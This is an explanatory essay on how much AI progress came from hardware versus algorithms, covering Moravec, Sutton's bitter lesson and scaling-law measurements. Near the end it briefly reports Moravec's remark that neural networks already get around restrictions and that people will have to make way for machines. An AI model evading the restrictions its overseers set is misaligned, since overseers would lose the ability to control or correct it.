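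Stockfish has a similar history. Its developers accept or reject a change by having the new version play tens of thousands of games against an older one. According to the Wikipedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, by June 2026 these tests had used more than 20,200 years of processor time for over 10 billion games. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, so only part of that work went into it. Finding a program that would have been good enough on a 486 still took large amounts of modern computing power. Better theory might have replaced some of those games, but nobody working at 1 MIPS could have found the same improvements by playing test games.

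### What nobody has tested

These experiments test chess programs and very small neural networks, not the kind of program McCarthy hoped for, which would reason with well-chosen representations of common-sense facts. Failure to find such a program can't refute him either, because an undiscovered one might still exist, and nobody has proved how much computation human-level reasoning requires.

The case that better programs would have sufficed is weaker for vision and robotics, because a robot's program has to work in real time. A 1 MIPS computer that receives ten pictures of 256 by 256 points a second can execute between one and two instructions for each point. Its program could ignore most of the picture, as people ignore much of what they see, but it would have to identify which parts to ignore before processing them.

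Researchers could now test his claim more fairly. They could give current AI systems an accurate simulation of a KL10, with its megabyte of memory and a few disks, and have them write the best program they can for understanding stories or planning everyday errands. The systems could use any amount of modern computing power to design the program, as long as it ran on the simulated KL10.

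## How much measured progress comes from hardware and how much from algorithms

Stockfish running on a slow computer matches Kasparov because programmers improved chess software for decades. Since 2013, researchers have tried to measure the contribution of better methods to progress in other parts of AI. If either methods or compute accounted for nearly 100 per cent of that progress, it would do much to settle the disagreement between McCarthy and Moravec.

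### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure this progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Suppose a laboratory buys hardware that does ten times as much calculation and finds a method that gets the same result with a fifth of the work. Its effective compute has grown 10 × 5 = 50 times, meaning that with the old method it would need 50 times its original compute to do as well.

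Because gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose new hardware multiplies effective compute by 10 and a new method multiplies it by 5, so that together they raise it from 1 to 50, a gain of 49. If the hardware came first, it added 9, or 18 per cent of the gain. If the method came first, it added 4 and the hardware added the other 45, or 92 per cent.

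Researchers avoid this problem in two ways. One is to measure progress on a logarithmic scale, where the order makes no difference and hardware gets 59 per cent of the credit. The other is to use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages the credit over all possible orders and gives hardware 55 per cent. Both figures depend on the convention chosen, and neither means the laboratory would have got more than half of the benefit without the new method.

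### Early measurements

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated the contribution of better algorithms by subtracting the estimated contribution of faster hardware from a field's total progress. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain roughly half of that. The share was also about half for Go programs and physics simulations. For factoring large numbers, Grace couldn't separate the two contributions. Overall, hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the progress, and better algorithms for the rest.

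Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where programs are improving quickly. Her fastest example was software for mixed-integer programming, which companies use for planning and scheduling. The software doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the data came from the head of a company that sells such software.

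Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared hardware and algorithms directly by running old and new programs on old and new computers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for problems like 3-SAT, programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Two decades of better algorithms therefore improved performance on this task about as much as two decades of better hardware.

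Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition by training networks designed between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counting the FLOP each used. The most efficient, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much calculation per pass. If hardware efficiency doubled every two years, it improved only 11-fold over the same period.

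They also estimated that physical compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Methods became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for a fifth of this growth. But hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would account for only a factor of eight in the growth of physical compute. The rest came from spending more money and using many chips at once, so compute's large share doesn't mean that better hardware contributed a large share.

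This measurement starts only once somebody has reached the chosen accuracy, so it leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself. Older methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach that accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress in computer vision varies by about a factor of ten, depending on whether researchers choose an easy or a difficult level of performance. At difficult levels, better algorithms explain almost all of the improvement.

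### Scaling laws and the 22,000-fold estimate

Researchers can measure language models more smoothly, because their performance follows simple formulas called scaling laws. One version is

L = E + A / C^α

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word fragment probability p, its loss on that fragment is the natural logarithm of 1/p, and L is the average over a test text. C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the avoidable loss, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. With α = 0.093, ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by 19 per cent, whether from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP or from 10^22 to 10^23.

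A better method that only lowers A saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while one that raises α saves a larger proportion as researchers use more compute.

Ho and colleagues fitted a more detailed version, with separate terms for parameters and text, to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better methods made each parameter and each word of text more useful by a constant percentage every year. On that assumption, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From this they extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in that time, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

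Ho and colleagues averaged over possible orders and attributed most of the improvement to compute. Its share ranged from 59 per cent, between a network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, to 95 per cent, between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-2 a year later.

They never observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and they warned that some methods might help only at certain scales. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later described another weakness, which is that the formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories that train the largest models also have the best methods, the formula can attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho cites Parker Whitfill's argument that true growth might be up to nine times slower, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

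Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at 16- to 60-fold a year for recent models, including improvements made after the main training run. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Ho's best guess is tenfold. At that rate, methods would have become a million times as efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Ho found this hard to believe, since the two models' algorithms don't look very different.

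### Removing the improvements one by one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Compute the older version needed |
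|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each stage of processing instead of after it | 1.87 times as much |
| A training procedure that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of telling the network where each fragment stands in the text | 1.44 times |
| A newer curve for the units | 1.17 times |
| A newer schedule for reducing the size of the steps | less than 1.05 times |

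These savings also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a 2017-style transformer by reversing four improvements at once. If the savings multiplied, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part matters.

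Even changing from an LSTM to a modern transformer reduced the computing needed by only a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: better training text, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each fragment. The total came to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

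### Gains that grow with compute

To find the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute:

| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss |
|---|---|
| About 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 times as much |
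| About 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 29 times |
| Typical level of 2017 | 77 times |
| Typical level of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP | more than 1,000 times |

The 2017-style transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so later design changes added little at any scale.

A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. OpenAI's rule was wrong partly because its researchers had fitted it to small models. The error made little difference at the scales they tested, but at the compute levels of 2023, following the rule took 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

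Extrapolated to 2023, all these gains multiply to about 3,360. The table shows how much of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate each explains on a logarithmic scale (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding):

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the 22,000-fold estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 59 per cent |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | 13 per cent |
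| Other improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 10 per cent |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | 19 per cent |

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale therefore make up 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The true share may be higher, because they counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies in which that gain also grows with compute. In one of them, the estimated gain is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP.

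The total is much less certain than the finding that the two scale-dependent changes explain most of the measured progress. The experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and reports that Gundlach's team was short of compute. Making the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP. The two changes still explained most of the measured progress in every variation the team tried.

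How large the growth looks also depends on the unit. On the fitted curves, switching from an LSTM to a transformer lowers the loss by about 0.56 at both 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. That reduction is equivalent to far more compute at the larger scale, because each further reduction in loss requires more compute there. Grace had noticed the same difficulty in chess, where doubling a program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines but adds only a fixed number of Elo points.

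### Measuring over one year or thirty

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so by that measure there is no progress.

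Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this matters little if companies compare each model with the previous year's methods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient.

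To find out what the new methods would achieve without extra compute, the company should use them to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold, and growth in compute would have inflated the first figure only slightly. Davidson concludes that scale-dependence is probably only a small obstacle to AI systems rapidly improving their own software on fixed hardware. He is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

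His argument is sound for short intervals, but it doesn't apply to the dispute about AI's first decades. On the curves from Gundlach and colleagues, tripling the compute increases the transformer's advantage by about half. Moravec's millionfold increase would multiply that advantage by about 200 without any further invention.

### What a researcher with one MIPS could have seen

At one operation per instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would need more than 30 years to do 10^15 FLOP. On the fitted curves, an LSTM does better than a transformer below about 10^13 FLOP, which would take the same computer about four months. This is only an illustration, because 10^13 FLOP is a thousand times below the range used for the fit, and a small change in the exponents would shift this threshold greatly. But Ho and colleagues also cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.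 Someone who thought of the transformer in 1985 could have tested it carefully and reasonably dropped it.

The benefits of a good idea may not show up in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, people tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became important in large models. Small tests can also make a bad idea look good, as they did with OpenAI's rule for dividing compute.

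The lack of ideas that McCarthy blamed and the lack of compute that Moravec blamed are therefore harder to separate than either of them suggested. The transformer would have cut the compute needed by perhaps a factor of eight if compute had not grown, and the same growth in compute would have achieved much less without the transformer. Most of the gain required both, so a claim that compute caused 60 per cent of progress depends mainly on the rule used to divide the credit.

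However, somebody still had to invent the transformer, which more compute alone wouldn't have done. At 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to transformers was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 352. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute, and at that rate laboratories would have needed a little over four years to make up for not having the transformer. Forethought thinks researchers would soon have found it anyway, because at large scale even a badly built transformer clearly beats an LSTM. That seems likely once somebody tries the design, but somebody has to think of it first. Some important ideas also don't need large experiments. For example, Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of fading error signals was mathematical.

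### Where better data belongs

Most of these estimates count any progress that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of it comes from better training text. Companies now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay specialist firms large sums to label examples.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of model design and training text by combining publicly known designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They judged the results by multiple-choice tests because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 relative to the oldest text, while the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7 relative to the oldest design.

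If the two savings multiplied, they would come to a factor of 44, but Patel and Han's figure for the combined yearly improvement implies a factor of only about 15 over the six years. They point out that their experiment also undervalues better designs, because much design work went into keeping very large training runs from failing. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

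Better training text doesn't fit neatly under either hardware or algorithms. In some ways it is more like the knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought programs lacked, except that people now select it instead of typing it in as rules. But selecting or writing the text can take a lot of compute, which these measurements often leave out.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can miss much of the compute behind a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Counting only the small model's training shows a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but omits the compute used to train the large model it learned from.

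## Whether the bitter lesson proves the hardware-first view right

Many people in the field think deep learning has settled the argument between Moravec and McCarthy, although nobody can divide the credit for AI's progress exactly. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta. Sutton argues that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

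### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. He says most researchers work as though their computers will never get faster, which would leave adding what people know about the task as the main way to improve a program. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But soon after a typical project ends, much more computation becomes available, and a simpler program that can use it performs better. Sutton admits that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because working on one takes time from the other, researchers get attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge makes a program more complicated and harder to scale up.

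The argument that expert knowledge loses in the long run holds only if that knowledge makes a program gain less from extra compute. Suppose a chess program full of expert knowledge starts 300 Elo points ahead of a plain one. If every tenfold increase in speed gives the expert program 100 points and the plain one 200, the plain program catches up after a thousandfold increase, which takes about 15 years if speed doubles every 18 months. If both gain 200 points, the plain one never catches up.

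Sutton supports his claim with four cases, some of which fit it better than others. In chess, he writes, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. That is true, but Deep Blue's builders spent most of their time before the rematch adding chess knowledge. Sutton's claim gets better support from a 2017 result, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish 8, which judged positions using rules its programmers had written by hand.

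Go is Sutton's best case. Programmers spent decades trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, and he writes that those efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. The first AlphaGo still began by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and played better.

Speech recognition is a less clear case. In Sutton's account, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in ARPA's programme of the 1970s. But Harpy, which met the programme's goals, relied on a grammar and pronunciations supplied by its builders, and learned probabilities became dominant later.

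Sutton says that modern computer vision networks have discarded hand-designed features and use only convolution and certain invariances. But convolution itself builds in human knowledge about pictures. In 2020, Google researchers tested how much this knowledge matters with the Vision Transformer, which leaves most of it out. Their network did worse than convolutional ones when trained on about a million pictures, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. This is what Sutton's argument predicts, provided that enough pictures are available.

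Sutton concludes from these cases that researchers should prefer search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute is added. He also argues that they should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry and build in only methods that can discover such things, because the world is endlessly complicated.

Sutton's advice to rely on general methods is much easier to apply in hindsight. The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project could have believed in 1982 that they were following it, since logical inference is a very general method and they spent ten years building faster machines for it. Sutton chose four fields in which a general method eventually won, so his cases can't show how often general methods fail.

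The winning methods are not simple either. Deep Blue depended on alpha-beta, and neural networks depend on backpropagation, so these methods are more than the "brute force computation" that the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert outsider, calls them in his notes on the essay. Alpha-beta and backpropagation are the kind of ideas McCarthy wanted, except that they concern how to search and learn rather than how to represent the world. Sutton concedes the point in passing when he writes that the older work in speech recognition proved a waste once computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

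### Where Sutton and Moravec differ

People often treat the two men's claims as one, although they answer different questions:

| | Moravec | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When will machines gain an ability? | Which methods win as computers get faster? |
| Computers in AI's first decades | Stuck near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 | Growing, though researchers ignored it |
| Why programs disappointed | Their machines were too weak | Researchers built in too much of what they knew |
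| Human knowledge | A program needs terabytes of it | A program should discover it |
| Measure of success | The human brain, at 100 million MIPS | Better performance than rival methods |
| Date | Cheap hardware of that power in the 2020s | None |

The disagreement in the second row is about history. If Moravec was right that AI's computers hardly improved for thirty years, researchers who treated their compute as constant were being realistic, and someone who followed Sutton's advice in 1960 would have waited a whole career for a much faster machine. Speeds actually grew until about 1975, then stayed flat for ten to fifteen years. That is shorter than Moravec's thirty years but still much longer than a research project.

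Sutton's bitter lesson and Moravec's hardware-first view could each be true without the other. Learning could beat hand-written knowledge at every level of compute, while human-level AI still needed a thousand times more computing power than a brain. Sutton would then be right and Moravec's dates wrong. Or engineers could have waited for fast computers and then reached human-level AI with carefully designed modules. That would have refuted Sutton, and it is close to what Moravec expected.

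### The case that Moravec was right

In April 2026 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen heard that a journalist was about to interview Moravec and quickly drew up a list of questions with the help of AI models. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), Gwern takes it as fact that Moravec was right and asks why "we" were all wrong about him. According to a Chinese account of the interview, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Gwern once found Moravec's reasoning a little like numerology, but later decided that the world was as Moravec had described it and that everyone else had been living in a fool's paradise.

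The success of large language models changed his mind. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that once researchers have a network design that they can enlarge easily, they need only train bigger versions on more data for increasingly sophisticated behaviour to emerge. His main evidence was GPT-3, for which OpenAI kept the basic design of GPT-2 and made it more than a hundred times larger. GPT-3 could do many tasks when given a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 mostly could not.

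This is better evidence than Sutton's cases because the method stayed nearly the same while the model grew. It shows that more compute and more text were enough to produce new abilities in a transformer. But Gwern's hypothesis applies only once a scalable architecture has been found, and the transformer dates from 2017. Someone who had made Dendral or a 1976 vision program a hundred times larger would have had no reason to expect new abilities.

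Samuel Albanie's "Compute Theory of Everything" also grew out of experience. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing vision systems with carefully chosen built-in assumptions. In early 2021 he was shocked when a simple system that used far more compute for its initial training did better. He now works on testing AI systems, and he considers one sentence from Moravec's 1998 paper among the most consequential in the field. In it, Moravec makes the forecasting claim that AI improves "at the same pace" as its researchers' hardware. Albanie expects no plateau, since companies have much larger computing centres on the way.

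Albanie treats Moravec and Sutton as making the same argument, presenting the bitter lesson as an explicit statement of Moravec's principle. His own story supports Sutton directly, since a general method beat a specialised one. It supports Moravec less directly, because a simple system's success in 2021 is weak evidence of whether anyone could have built a good one in 1976 with more computing power.

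### Human design, data and energy

Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people design the structure of a convolutional network, so human ingenuity had moved there rather than disappeared. Such networks also needed far more examples than a child does. Brooks added that a brain runs on about 20 watts, that machine learning chips use much more, and that Moore's law was slowing. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution requires, including human work.

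The objection about design was fair in 2019, but the Vision Transformer weakened it a year later. The objections about energy and data are about cost, which matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to build such a system, but an expensive system that works still supports the bottleneck claim. The slowdown in hardware is a bigger threat to the forecasting claim, but it hasn't weakened that claim yet because companies have made up for it by buying many more chips.

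Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied the following month in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He thought Sutton had paid too little attention to data. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but a self-driving car meets rare situations that are missing from its recordings, and a doctor may have only a few patients with a given disease. Where data is scarce, a program needs built-in assumptions to fill the gaps. This is the most useful correction to the bitter lesson because it helps predict when the lesson will fail. The Vision Transformer results also support it, since built-in knowledge helped with a million pictures and stopped helping with 300 million. Language models had enough data because people had already written and digitised a vast amount of text.

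That text makes it hard to say whether language models follow the lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton was doubtful. He agreed that language models use massive computation, but said that they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge by imitating what people write. He said they have no goal of their own and get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of researchers relying on human knowledge.

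Sutton is being consistent, but his position shows that the lesson can be made to fit either outcome. His followers can credit compute if language models keep succeeding, or blame the models' reliance on human knowledge if something else replaces them. Developers have also blurred the distinction by training language models with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers and the models get feedback on whether they were right.

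Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, has since argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and ability is loose and changes quickly. Small recent models often beat much larger ones from a few years earlier, and scaling laws predict a model's loss better than its abilities. She is right about the small models, although developers often train them on the output of large ones. Her argument weakens forecasts based on compute more than it weakens the claim that a lack of compute held AI back.

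### What Moravec got wrong

Huxiu reports that Moravec, interviewed in April 2026, thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted and won't need much longer. He says of his foresight that people sometimes just get lucky.

He also admits that advanced AI has turned out quite differently from what he imagined. He had expected engineers to build a robot's mind from purpose-built modules, writing in particular abilities and permitting or forbidding particular behaviour. As late as 1998 he thought specialised control programs were better for robots than neural networks. Today's networks instead develop their abilities during training, with little human guidance about how, and the article compares them to growing crystals.

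Moravec did expect programs on fast machines to learn, but he seems to have thought that learning would tune a structure people had designed. He missed how much of the structure learning could supply.

In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks along the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon. But Moravec told the interviewer that he would never have expected Hinton's silly ideas to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Neural networks had reminded him of a cargo cult, whose followers build bamboo aeroplanes and control towers and hope that real cargo will arrive. He thought researchers were copying a structure they didn't understand. Huxiu notes that people used much the same reasoning against Moravec. It also closely resembles McCarthy's view that programmers must understand a mechanism before they can build it, so the two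 old opponents made the same mistake on this question.

The mistake also affects what he expects of machines. When he imagined AI as software that people write, he thought they would choose every detail of its motives. He no longer believes this, and points out that neural networks already get around restrictions. He thinks people will have to make way for the machines in any case.

Moravec was also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. In *The Universal Robot*, he compared the best robots of the early 1990s to simple invertebrates and said that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like senses and movement possible. He later described robots with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. He expected human reasoning to come last, in machines that could already see and move well.

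Language models learned to write, program and prove theorems without first passing through the animal-like stages Moravec expected, while robots have made slower progress with ordinary physical work. Gwern's list of questions includes whether learning without a body refutes Moravec's belief that intelligence has to grow out of physical experience. It certainly shows that physical experience was not the only route. Moravec's paradox, his observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning, holds up rather well, but it should have made him doubt that robots would be the first intelligent machines.

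Moravec's experience with robot vacuum cleaners is a small piece of evidence that ability did not simply follow hardware in robotics, the field he knew best. He told the interviewer that his current Roborock is the first to do what he had expected of such robots in the 1980s. Graphics cards had passed his thousandfold increase in power well before that.

### The forecasting claim in late 2026

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up very well. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second and expected a supercomputer to match it by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. A few years later he raised the estimate to 100 trillion. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $1,999 gaming graphics card released in 2025, has a peak speed of about 100 trillion operations a second, although these are simple multiplications and additions, and the card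 has 32 gigabytes of memory instead of the terabytes Moravec thought intuition needed.

Moravec's dates for human-level AI are harder to score, partly because people disagree about what he predicted. In a mock history from MIRI (2021), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, he announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. This seems to confuse his date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer with a date for the AI itself. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), ten years after the book, the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots were still forty years away, as they had been in 1988. Moravec asked for patience, and remarked that fusion power now seemed only ten years off. In a 1995 *Wired* article, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he expected robots to do every job at least as well as people by about 2040.

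So the date has not passed, and AI systems that settle open problems in mathematics make it look much less foolish than it did in 1998. But the supercomputer arrived early, in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator had more than three times the computing power that *Mind Children* estimated for a human brain. Moravec could fairly answer that AI researchers didn't have the machine, which was used for climate science, but no one had a program that would have made it intelligent.

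Moravec's estimates also left out most of the computation needed for training. At 100 trillion operations a second, a brain does about 6 × 10^22 operations in its first 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, over 300 times as many. Running such a model takes much less. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment and writes 50 fragments a second does about 10 trillion operations a second, which happens to be his 1988 figure. He expected manufacturers to train robots on much larger machines, but he based his dates on the price of the machine inside the robot.

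Most of the growth in the largest training runs after 2012 came from higher spending. A forecaster with a perfect chart of personal computer prices would have missed that growth, because the chart couldn't show when somebody would spend a hundred million dollars on one run.

The claim about "the same pace" in the sentence Albanie admires is difficult to check without choosing a unit. Albanie cites METR's measurements of the software tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. That length rose from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, a factor of 58, though the latest figure is very uncertain. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, it rose roughly twelvefold in the same period. In chess, a twelvefold increase in speed adds about 200 Elo points. Neither gain obviously kept the same pace as the increase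 in computing power.

Progress can also speed up without faster growth in training compute, as METR found at Anthropic. More compute for experiments may have helped, but a forecast based on training runs alone would have underestimated how fast progress was.

Elon Musk's forecast erred in the opposite direction. In April 2024 he said that AI hardware was growing about tenfold every nine months to a year, also mentioned software breakthroughs, and guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, counts this as a miss and notes that Musk has since predicted superhuman ability at everything digital by the end of 2027. Musk may turn out to be only a little early, but his error still shows that nobody can predict a date from hardware growth without knowing how much hardware the job takes.

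### Enough, or only needed

The last fifteen years support the bottleneck claim better than the forecasting claim. All the leading systems of 2026 learned from more data than any computer of 1990 could have processed in a researcher's lifetime. Weak machines were therefore a barrier to this way of building AI, and McCarthy's doubt that vastly more power would help looks wrong in hindsight.

But this success can't show whether compute was enough, or whether AI needed it at all. Both the machines and the methods changed between 1976 and 2026, which leaves two combinations that history never tried:

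| | Computers of 1976 | Computers of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1976 | Disappointing results | Not tried |
| Methods of 2026 | Not tried | Success |

If more compute was enough, the old methods should succeed on new machines, and if it was necessary, even the best possible methods should fail on old ones. Given only the results from 1976 and 2026, either claim, both or neither could be true, because the methods and the machines both changed between those years.

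Small experiments have tested old methods on new hardware and new methods on old hardware. Neural networks trained with backpropagation, a method from the 1980s, read digits far better with a graphics card and a few refinements, while Cyc's general reasoner gained very little from decades of faster hardware. Modern chess software plays very well at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer, but language models small enough for such a computer don't perform well. The importance of hardware therefore differs from task to task, and nobody has run either kind of experiment for human-level intelligence.

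The history is even harder to interpret because investment followed success. After AlexNet won in 2012, companies bought far more chips for neural networks, and they did so again after ChatGPT. Some of the compute that accompanies each advance is therefore a result of the previous advance. A method that worked for reasons other than compute would also have attracted investors, and its compute and ability would have risen together in much the same way.
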